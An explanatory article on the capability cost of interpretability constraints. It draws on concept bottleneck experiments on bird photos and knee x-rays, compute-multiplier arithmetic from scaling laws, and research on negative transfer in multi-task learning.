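# The capability cost of interpretability constraints, with evidence from multi-task learning

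## What an interpretability constraint is and how its cost is measured

Neural networks learn their own internal features, which people usually cannot interpret. An interpretability constraint is a requirement, built into a network's design or training, that some of those features represent properties people have chosen and can name. People can then inspect the features behind an output and, in some designs, correct them. It is an open question whether a network with this constraint performs worse than the same network without it, and by how much.

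*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested how an interpretability constraint affects accuracy, using 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. One classifier predicted the species directly from pixels. Others had to first predict 112 yes-or-no attributes, describing features such as wing colour and beak shape, and then identify the species from those attributes alone. The direct classifier misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the best attribute-first classifier.

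That gap of 2.4 percentage points could have several causes. Learning to recognise wing colour may interfere with learning to recognise species. The 112 attributes may omit features that distinguish one sparrow species from another. Or predicting the attributes may use parameters and computation that species recognition needs. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the size of the gap isn't enough to determine which causes are responsible.

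### Three designs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new list for the next layer. The list at an intermediate layer is called a hidden representation. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the training program takes many thousands of small steps against it. If a network has several outputs, the layers they all share are called the trunk, and each output has its own small head on top. A concept here means a property that people can name and label and that the network learns to represent.

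Designers can attach concepts to a trunk in three main ways:

```
Concept branch            photo → trunk → species
                                  trunk → concepts

Bottleneck                photo → trunk → concepts → species

Bottleneck with bypass    photo → trunk → concepts → species
                                  trunk → bypass channel → species
```

The concept branch is the mildest constraint. It is a case of multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, so findings from that field bear directly on how much it reduces capability. Concept training shapes the trunk, but the species head doesn't use the concept outputs as input. If a birder changes "red wing" to "black wing", the predicted species stays the same.

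In a bottleneck, the same correction can change the predicted species because the species head receives only the concept values. But this also means the head cannot use any information the concepts omit. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, regard some loss of accuracy as inevitable in practice, since people can rarely write a concept list that captures everything a task needs.

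A bypass channel carries the missing information around the concepts and can restore accuracy to the level of an unconstrained network. But the species head may then rely on the bypass instead of the concepts. Debot and Marra measure this by replacing the bypass signal with one that does not depend on the input, then counting how often the prediction stays the same. Networks trained only for accuracy did badly on this test, even on a digit-addition task where the concepts held all the necessary information. So a bypass can recover accuracy while reducing interpretability, and an accuracy table will show only the gain. Penalizing use of the bypass can sometimes improve interpretability with little loss of accuracy. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the most accurate linear model with such a penalty scored 84.75%, against 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from the bypass to named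 concepts.

### One loss for two jobs

The usual way to train any of these designs is to add the two objectives together:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task measures the error on species, L_concept measures the error on the concepts, and λ (lambda) is a number the developer picks. A step that lowers the concept loss by one unit lowers the total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than λ. Each step updates the trunk using the task gradient plus λ times the concept gradient. When the two gradients conflict, the network can end up worse at the main task than if it had trained on that task alone, which is called negative transfer.

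At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect and the network is an ordinary one. At the other extreme, Koh and colleagues treat an infinite λ as equivalent to training in sequence: the network learns the concepts first, and the species head then learns from the finished concept predictions. Their bird results follow this order, with 17.5% error for the ordinary network, 19.9% for joint training at λ = 0.01, and 24.3% for training in sequence. (The value 0.01 is less tiny than it looks. The formula sums 112 concept losses, so together they carry a weight of about 1.1.)

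A low λ has a drawback that the error rate doesn't measure. The same researchers also trained a network to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. When they set λ to 0.01, the concept values drifted from the meanings of their names, and replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Although the network had a concept bottleneck, a radiologist could not have used it to interpret or correct the grades.

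### The units of cost

The capability tax is the performance a model loses, or the extra resources it needs, because of a constraint, compared with an otherwise identical model without it. The terminology is not settled. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment tax" for the expressive capacity lost or the extra supervision needed to get readable concepts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability tax" for longer training time. Before comparing two claims, it helps to check which unit each is in.

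Accuracy points are the most familiar unit, but they can mislead, as the bird dataset shows. Koh and colleagues cleaned noisy labels by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 attribute values. A network can therefore match the wing-colour label by recognising the species from its head, even when the wing is out of sight. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses the original labels for each photograph, which differ from the voted labels for almost one in five photograph-attribute pairs. Classifiers given only the original attribute labels reached 37.5% species accuracy, while reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. The original labels are noisy because only one crowdworker labelled each photograph, so 37.5% is not a hard ceiling. Still, a good part of the reported accuracy probably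 comes from leakage, meaning concept values that carry task information beyond the concept they are named for. The 2.4-point drop in accuracy may be small partly because the constraint was loose.

Language models need a finer measure, which is their loss at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 3.00 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 5.0% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.03 nats to about 4.8%. Such small differences are easy to measure but hard to interpret, which is the main reason to restate them as compute.

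The compute multiplier is the number of times more training compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain f(C) of a new training method so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. A constraint that increases the compute needed has f below 1, and its multiplier is 1/f. The gain can change with scale, so a multiplier measured on small models may not hold for large ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most connections are zero. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of ordinary models with comparable capability. This constraint, which involves no concept list, is at the high end of the range.

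Other costs are overheads that never appear in the loss:

- Parameters. In the language models of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a study by the company Guide Labs, the concept module takes up about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million size and about 4% at 8 billion. With a fixed concept list the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the trunk grows with the square of the width times the number of layers.
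- Labels. Someone, or some other model, has to annotate the training data with concepts. Koh and colleagues name this as a drawback of their method.
- Training time. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

### Why the comparison needs a twin

A constrained model should be compared with a model that has the same trunk, data, optimiser and training compute, but not the constraint. More data or compute lowers the loss, so if the two models differ in either, the gap between them mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of the resources. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sets a similar standard for compute-equivalent gains, under which the compared models should share, where possible, their architecture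 and training method apart from size, data and the change under test.

The bird experiment comes close to this standard. Its ordinary network already had a layer 112 numbers wide, trained without a concept loss. When Koh and colleagues removed that layer, the error fell only from 17.5% to 17.3%, less than the variation between random seeds. The layer's narrowness therefore explains almost none of the gap, which suggests that the concepts themselves are the cause.

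Madsen and colleagues built pairs of language models with the same backbone, data, optimiser and schedule, differing only in whether they included the concept module. They still had to set slightly higher compute targets for the concept versions, because in the smallest models the module is bigger than the backbone. Any paired design has some version of this problem. Matching parameter counts leaves the constrained model with a smaller backbone, and matching compute leaves it with either a smaller backbone or fewer training tokens. In both cases, the constrained model also learns from concept labels that the other model never had, and the comparison doesn't count the work of producing them.

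### From loss to compute

Over a wide range of training compute C, a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of C. Madsen and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.060 for ordinary models that predict text from left to right. Older estimates are close, at about −0.054 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and about −0.05 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

Suppose the plain model follows L = A · C^(−0.06), where A is a constant, and the constrained model's loss is 1% higher at every level of compute. To bring it back down to the plain model's loss, a developer must multiply its compute by some m for which

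1.01 · m^(−0.06) = 1, so m = 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18.

A 2% higher loss gives 1.02^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.39. The exponent is so small that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, and modest losses therefore turn into large bills:

| Extra loss | Compute multiplier, exponent −0.06 | Compute multiplier, exponent −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 2% | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 5% | 2.26 | 2.65 |
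| 10% | 4.90 | 6.73 |

This arithmetic assumes that enough compute would drive the loss to zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so many scaling laws include a floor, called the irreducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as L(C) = L_∞ + A · C^(−α), where L_∞ is that floor. In a separate fit, Madsen and colleagues put the floor for their plain model at 1.857 nats. With that floor, a 1% excess is 2.6% of the loss that compute can still remove when the loss is 3.0 nats, and 6.4% when it is 2.2 nats. The same percentage excess therefore takes a larger multiple of compute to undo as models improve, and the multipliers in the table are most reliable near the scales at which the exponent was measured.

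### Must there be a cost?

One argument that interpretability constraints must reduce capability is that a network without the constraint can compute any function it could compute with it, so the best unconstrained network cannot be worse. Practitioners seem to reason similarly. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes many of them as hesitant to give up the accuracy of black-box models.

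Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Rudin criticizes a well-known chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin also considers it unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference. Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from structured data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the most accurate models were sparse ones that the team improved by reading them and correcting the data. Rudin argues that many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, so an interpretable one is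 likely to be among them, but grants that finding it can take more computation and expertise. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) later said there was "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff", while acknowledging that very sparse models nearly always lose accuracy.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns the best network that exists, while Rudin is talking about the networks people find with finite data, where a constraint can help. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured a lower error for the jointly trained bottleneck (0.418) than for the ordinary network (0.441), on a scale from 0 to 3. But Rudin's best cases are tables whose columns already mean something to a person, such as age or number of prior arrests. Pixels and raw text have no such columns, so a network that reads them has to learn the concepts as well as the task.

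## Concept prediction as an extra task, and where the comparison breaks down

Multi-task learning seems to give a simple reason to expect interpretability constraints to cost something:

Premise 1: Training a network to predict concepts adds tasks to its trunk.

Premise 2: Adding tasks to a trunk sometimes makes a network worse at its main task.

Conclusion: Training a network to predict concepts will sometimes make it worse at its main task.

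Some extra tasks hurt a model's performance, and concept prediction is an extra task, but it doesn't follow that concept prediction hurts performance. It could be one of the harmless tasks. Supporting the conclusion would require either measuring the effect directly or showing that concept tasks resemble the tasks that do harm. The argument also leaves out the effect of a bottleneck, which limits the information that can reach the output. Ordinary multi-task learning has no such limit.

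### Are concepts the harmful kind of task?

The capability tax on a bird classifier depends only on how well it identifies species, so getting worse at predicting wing colour doesn't count. This makes wing colour an auxiliary task as defined in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), where progress on the auxiliary task matters only if it raises the main task's score. Some findings from multi-task learning are therefore poor guides to the tax, because joint training can lower the average score across ten tasks while improving the main one.

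Du and colleagues tested how much the choice of auxiliary task matters. The main task was to classify whether a photograph showed one class of object, and the auxiliary task was to do the same for a second class. Some pairs of classes were similar, such as trimarans and catamarans, while others were dissimilar, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. With similar pairs, the auxiliary task raised accuracy early in training but made little difference to final accuracy. With dissimilar pairs, a network that gave both tasks equal weight was less accurate throughout training than one that learned the main task alone.

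Predicting concepts that people choose should mostly be similar to the main task, because people choose concepts that are relevant to the label. For example, radiologists use bone spurs and joint-space narrowing to assign the arthritis grade. The link is even closer in the bird data of Koh and colleagues, where a majority vote within each species sets the attribute labels, so the species fully determines all 112 of them.

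But adding a plausible concept can still make a model less accurate. The x-ray data originally had 18 clinical concepts, eight of which were absent from at least 95% of the images. The researchers dropped these eight after finding that there were too few positive examples to learn them well and that including them in the bottleneck made the arthritis grades less accurate. So the missing premise holds for only some concepts, and whether it holds depends on more than a concept's relevance to the label.

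### What a bottleneck adds

Training a concept branch may change what the trunk computes, but the species head can still use all of it. In a bottleneck model, the species head receives only the concepts, so, as Debot and Marra point out, the concepts limit how accurate the prediction can be. Two networks could differ in this way even if they had the same trunk and the same two losses. Studies of negative transfer don't measure this limit, because every head in their networks has access to the shared representation.

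Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, worked out the difference mathematically for a very simple case. Their networks have three layers and are linear, meaning that each step only multiplies its input by a matrix. Under Bayesian learning, the expected error on new data shrinks roughly as c/n, where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant that depends on the design. For a bottleneck with N inputs, K concepts and M outputs,

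c = (M + N) · K / 2,

which is half the number of parameters. If the concepts are extra outputs instead, the network behaves like an ordinary one that happens to have M + K outputs. Its constant depends on the number of hidden units and on how many independent quantities lie behind the data.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, 10 concepts and one output. The bottleneck has c = 505. If the ten concepts overlap so heavily that they amount to five independent quantities, a network with 10 hidden units and the concepts as extra outputs has c = 280, so it needs a little over half as much data as the bottleneck to reach the same error. With ten independent concepts and 50 hidden units, the network has c = 525 and needs slightly more data than the bottleneck. These numbers show that the two designs can learn at different rates from the same labels, even when the concept list is complete. They are not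 estimates of the capability tax, because the theory assumes that the concepts contain everything the output depends on, and its error includes mistakes on the concepts.

The restricted route does not always do worse in practice. *ConceptCoder* (2026) describes a model that reads program code and predicts concepts for every statement. It compares two designs for detecting security vulnerabilities. In one, the concept head and the task head both read the shared layers. In the other, the task head receives the concept predictions. The second design performed better, and the paper uses it for its reported results.

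### An experiment that separates the two effects

To find out how much of a performance gap comes from the added concept tasks and how much from the bottleneck, researchers need to compare three networks: an ordinary one, one that predicts concepts as a side task, and one that must base its final prediction on the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained all three in 2020, although they included the side-task network only as an extra baseline.

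They used 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients, along with the bird photographs, and began from image networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. They trained the bottleneck in three ways:

- Independent. The trunk learns to predict the concepts from the image, and the head learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The head first receives the trunk's predictions at test time.
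- Sequential. The head learns from the trunk's finished concept predictions, so it can adjust to their mistakes.
- Joint. Trunk and head learn together, so the task loss can also reshape the concept predictions.

For joint training, the researchers chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping the concept predictions accurate, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. In the side-task network, an extra loss encouraged the last layer to predict the concepts, but the label prediction did not have to pass through them. The researchers tried several weights for this loss too.

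The table gives errors on held-out images. The knee column shows the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake on the 0-to-3 scale, and the ranges are two standard deviations across random seeds.

| Network | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
| Concepts as a side task | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
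| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |

Adding concept prediction as a side task improved the network's performance on its main task on both datasets. On the birds, it lowered the error by 1.3 percentage points. Moving from there to the joint bottleneck raised the error by 3.7 points, leaving the joint bottleneck 2.4 points worse than the ordinary network. If interference between the tasks were the main cause of that gap, the side-task network should also have done worse than the ordinary one, but the loss appears only when the species head has to work from the concepts alone.

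On the knee data, the side task lowered the error by 0.016, and the joint bottleneck lowered it by another 0.007. The second difference is within the variation between seeds, so it is safer to say that the bottleneck did not raise the error than that it lowered it.

Some of the 3.7 points may come from requiring the joint bottleneck to keep its concepts accurate, and not from routing predictions through them. The side-task network could use whatever concept-loss weight suited the main task. If the concept loss does harm, a developer can lower its weight until the network is almost an ordinary one. That is a real advantage of a concept branch, but it means the baseline cannot rule out harm from concept training at a high fixed weight.

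A bird's species determines its attribute labels, so the labels add nothing new about any single photograph, but they do show which species share a feature. A network that learns "black wing" from crows and blackbirds together has more examples of it than either species provides alone, which probably explains some of the side task's gain on the birds.

The joint and sequential bird networks have the same architecture, but their species errors differ by 4.4 points, probably because only joint training lets the species loss adjust the concept values. The joint network's concepts were still slightly more accurate, with 3.1% wrong against 3.4% for the sequential network. Concept accuracy measures only whether each value gives the correct yes or no, so leakage in the exact values can go undetected. On the knees, joint training made the concepts slightly less accurate (an error of 0.543 against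 0.527) and did not improve the grade predictions.

### Fewer examples and changed backgrounds

A performance loss measured at one dataset size may not hold at another. When Koh and colleagues trained on smaller samples of the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network trained on all of it. The benefit was much smaller on the birds, where the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network when data were scarce but less accurate with the full dataset.

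They also sketched a theory of when a bottleneck should save data. Suppose the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With enough training data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

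((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, and concept noise at a tenth of the label noise, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about 0.5. A short list of clean concepts reduces how much the model has to learn. But the setting guarantees that the concepts are enough to predict the label, which may not be true for real bird species.

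The bottleneck's effect on accuracy also depends on the test photographs. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%, although the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 points higher on ordinary photographs. An ordinary network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. That shortcut is less useful for predicting concepts, because a concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds. The test was artificial, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every concept list to give this protection.

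### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues set aside the side-task network because correcting its concepts does not change the predicted species, a limitation of any concept branch. On capability alone, the network would be the obvious choice for birds.

In a concept intervention, a user replaces a bottleneck's predicted concept with the right value, and the head recomputes the label. The researchers simulated this by taking the right values from the dataset. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much bigger change than any difference between the networks in the table. On the bird data, they corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several such corrections, partly because the researchers chose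 the groups at random and many were probably irrelevant to the bird.

These gains come from a person and a network working together, so comparing them directly with the results of an ordinary network working alone would be unfair. The simulated experts also always gave the "true" concept values. In the knee dataset, most of these values came from a single radiologist, and in the bird dataset they were majority-vote labels.

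Making a network easier to correct can make it less accurate when nobody corrects it. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck graded best, because its head had learned from true values. With none corrected, it did slightly worse than the other two. On the birds, the head of the joint bottleneck reads raw scores instead of probabilities, so no set value means "yes", and Koh and colleagues had to pick a score near the top of the range seen in training. A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its uncorrected error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. That increase is about as large as the original gap between the joint bottleneck and the ordinary network.

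An alternative is to train an ordinary network and read the concepts out of it afterwards. The researchers tried this with linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to a network's hidden representation. On the bird dataset, the probes got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, about three times as many as the bottlenecks did. Even with an accurate probe, the user wouldn't know how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

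### Do current concept models match ordinary ones?

The 2020 figures are out of date because image networks have improved and many developers have replaced human annotators with models that propose and label the concepts. Results from 2026 range from no measurable gap to a gap of more than ten points, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each team compared.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tested several kinds of concept model with and without a penalty that discourages the concepts from carrying surplus information about the image. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built their concept models on pretrained encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. A language model wrote the concept lists, and a model that scores how well a text matches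 an image supplied the concept values for training. They compared these concept models with an unconstrained linear probe that predicted the class directly from the same encoder. The table shows the best concept model Galliamov and colleagues reported on each dataset and three of the comparisons by Tapli and colleagues.

| Source | Images | Unconstrained accuracy | Concept model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
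| Galliamov and colleagues | Birds | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Animals (AwA2) | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Everyday objects (aPY) | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Tapli and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, older encoder | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Tapli and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, newer encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Tapli and colleagues | Scenes (Places365), older encoder | 47.3% | 35.4% |

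The 14-point gap on the birds is not directly comparable to the 2.4 points of 2020, because the unconstrained classifier in the newer study is about nine points more accurate than the one Koh and colleagues used. Training time also affects the gap. A plain joint bottleneck reached 70.8% after 100 passes through the data and 79.5% after 1,000, close to the 80.1% of the 2020 version, while its concept accuracy hardly changed. The concept models in this study also differ in their underlying image networks and training lengths, so the gaps do not compare otherwise identical models. They still suggest that the accuracy loss is large for telling 200 bird species apart and small or absent for coarser categories.

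Galliamov and colleagues also repeated the correction experiment. With the plain joint bottleneck, accuracy sometimes fell partway through a series of correct interventions, which they attribute to leakage. Their penalized models improved steadily as the researchers corrected more concepts. This difference would matter to a user who relies on interventions, but ordinary test accuracy wouldn't show it.

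The comparisons by Tapli and colleagues are closer to a twin design, because both models use the same encoder. The gap between the concept model and the probe seems to depend more on the model that supplies the concept values than on the encoder. With the older encoder, switching to a better source of values raised the concept model from 85.6% to 90.1%, against 91.3% for the probe. With the newer encoder and the weaker source, a gap of 3 points remained, so the better encoder alone did not close it. The concept models also had an extra nonlinear layer and were trained partly to imitate the probe. Without the imitation, the older-encoder model in the table scored 82.3% instead of 85.5%.

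Some concept models match ordinary ones because their concepts don't constrain the prediction. In several earlier designs, one linear layer turned the encoder's output into concepts and another turned the concepts into a class. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the bottleneck doesn't restrict the classifier. Tapli and colleagues showed this by replacing the concept list with random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes stayed above 85%. With a nonlinear layer before the concepts, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. If a model does equally well with irrelevant concepts, its accuracy isn't evidence that interpretability can be added without reducing capability, so anyone who reports a small gap should test for this.

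The cost also seems to depend on whether the concepts suit the task. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) modified CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that both the image and the text pass through concept values before the model compares them. When they trained it for a particular dataset, using concepts a language model had written for that dataset's classes, its accuracy averaged 3.94% below CLIP's. When they instead used a general-purpose concept list and no dataset-specific training, the shortfall was 9.84%. Because the training also differed, the concept list may explain only part of the increase.

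*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest match on average, without asking people to choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many rarely active parts, first finds thousands of unnamed features in a pretrained encoder. The method then trains an unconstrained classifier on that encoder and builds a bottleneck one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that best accounts for what the bottleneck still fails to reproduce. Across six image datasets, the final bottlenecks used 145 features on average and scored 0.4 points below the unconstrained classifier. On two text datasets, the gap was under 0.2 points, with about 100 features. Harder tasks needed more features. For seven types of skin lesion, the bottleneck needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own final accuracy.

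This nearly removes the gap, but it also relaxes the constraint. The features are selected from those the encoder already had and named only afterwards, so they may not include what a dermatologist would want to check. Stammer and colleagues say a person should still review the names. They also warn that if the unconstrained classifier relies on a misleading shortcut, a bottleneck selected to match it will reproduce the shortcut.

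## When an added task hurts the main task

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, networks that also learned to predict concepts became slightly better at grading knee X-rays and recognising birds. Other added tasks make a network worse at its main task, sometimes much worse. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from vision, translation and multilingual language models. Concept prediction only partly resembles those cases, so the findings may not apply to it.

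### What counts as negative transfer

Negative transfer is a difference between two training runs. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, call a transfer negative when training on both tasks gives a worse result on the main task's validation data than training on the main task alone. In symbols,

harm = L_joint − L_alone,

where both terms are the main task's loss on examples held out from training. A positive value means negative transfer. The definition doesn't require otherwise identical networks, as the capability tax does, or good tuning of both. The difference may therefore have one of several causes that look like interference.

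An added task can slow convergence, in which case the joint network would reach the same loss if it trained for longer. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs on multilingual language models, scores pairs of languages only by training speed. It records the loss of a one-language model after 42 billion tokens, then counts how many tokens a model needs to reach that loss when half its text is in a second language. A score of zero means exactly twice as many, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A negative score means the model needed more than twice as many, but it doesn't show that the model would end up worse.

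Another cause is underweighting. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) trained models to translate English into 15 languages. Each language's share of the training examples was proportional to its number of available sentence pairs raised to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. Czech has 332 times as many sentence pairs as Gujarati, so it appears in the training examples 332 times as often at T = 1, but only about 3.2 times as often at T = 5.

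The table gives their scores for translation into Czech on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Model size | Czech only | 15 languages, T = 1 | 15 languages, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million parameters | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 704 million parameters | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 |

For the large model, whether the other 14 languages helped or hurt Czech depended only on the temperature. A researcher who tried only T = 5 would have reported negative transfer and attributed it to the languages. For the small model, none of the temperatures tried brought the joint score near 19.6, so underweighting is a less likely explanation.

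Overfitting can also look like interference, because a network that memorises its training examples does badly on new ones, whatever other tasks it learns. Comparing training losses helps to separate the two, since interference should make the joint network fit its training data less well. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, compared joint networks with well-tuned single-task networks of the same size. Even when the joint networks did better on test data, they generally did no better on the training data. An added task therefore seems to make the main task harder to fit while also discouraging memorising. The result on held-out data depends on which effect is stronger, which may be why the same added task can help one team's network and hurt another's.

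Many researchers suspect that conflicting gradients cause negative transfer, though *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) describes their role as a topic of debate.

### Two targets that share one unit

Interference can arise even with perfect training and unlimited data, as a very small network shows. Suppose the inputs are independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The main task is to predict one weighted sum of the inputs, and the added task is to predict another. Each set of weights is a vector in the input space. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees.

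The trunk is one unit wide, so it can pass on only one weighted sum, and each head can only multiply that number by a constant. If the trunk's direction is at an angle φ to a target, the best constant is cos φ, and the remaining mean squared error is

1 − cos²φ = sin²φ.

Training on the main task alone would set the trunk to φ = 0, with no error. With two equally weighted tasks, training minimises sin²φ + sin²(60° − φ). The minimum is at φ = 30°, halfway between the targets, where each task has an error of sin²30° = 0.25. A second unit would remove the error, because the trunk could then represent both directions.

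The developer can also keep one unit and give the added task a smaller weight w. The best angle then satisfies

tan 2φ = w · sin 120° / (1 + w · cos 120°),

which gives these results:

| Weight on the added task | Angle from the main target | Main-task error | Added-task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 15° | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 7.0° | 0.015 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.6° | 0.002 | 0.71 |

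Halving the added task's weight removes almost three-quarters of the harm to the main task, because for small angles the error grows with the square of the angle. This is one reason to expect a lightly weighted concept branch to do little harm. But the network then predicts the concept badly, which defeats the purpose of adding the branch.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs. A trunk of width r should represent the r strongest directions in a weighted sum over all the tasks. Because the weights add up, a weight that looks negligible for one concept may be large for a list of thousands. For example, ten concepts that all point in the direction of the added task, each with a weight of 0.1, affect the trunk as much as one concept with a weight of 1, and the main task's error goes back up to 0.25.

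Adding an unrelated concept can also hurt the main task. If the two targets are at right angles and the trunk has one unit, that unit represents only the target with the higher weight, and the model learns nothing about the other. With k equally weighted targets at right angles to each other and a trunk of width r, the total error is k − r, so each missing unit adds as much error as failing one whole task.

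### Relatedness is a weak guide

In the example, the added task would do less harm if the angle between the targets were smaller. This suggests that developers should combine related tasks, but experiments only partly support this advice.

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on each of the 31 combinations of five tasks: semantic segmentation (naming the kind of object at each pixel), depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), keypoints and edges. They used about four million images from 3D scans of some 600 buildings. They repeated the experiment in four settings: a network of about 4 million parameters, one of 16.5 million, the larger network with only 5% of the images, and the larger network with a different set of tasks.

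Depth and surface normals both describe 3D shape, and an earlier study of transfer learning had found them to be the closest pair among these five tasks. In the small network, training them together slightly lowered their average performance. The best pair was surface normals and edges, with an average gain of 4%. Similar tasks did help each other in the fourth setting, where four tasks about 3D shape produced gains in 11 of 12 cases, but never more than 5%. Across the 20 combinations of a main task and a partner, the effects in the small network had almost no correlation with those in the larger one (0.08).

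Adding surface normal prediction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but the predictions of the normals usually got worse. For a concept model, only the effect on the main task matters. Segmentation is probably the closest of these main tasks to recognising a bird species, since both involve naming what is in the picture. With all the images, segmentation improved with every partner in both networks, by between 0.03% and 10.8%. With 5% of the images, it got worse with three of its four partners, by up to 12.6%. Added tasks therefore helped segmentation more when data were plentiful, the opposite of what people often expect.

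These percentages understate the capability tax. Standley and colleagues compared each two-task network with single-task networks half its size, because they wanted to save computation at inference. Compared with full-size single-task networks, the small two-task networks had 7.6% higher loss on average, and the five-task network had 19% higher loss. But the researchers weighted all the losses equally and did not search for better settings, so underweighting may account for part of the 19%.

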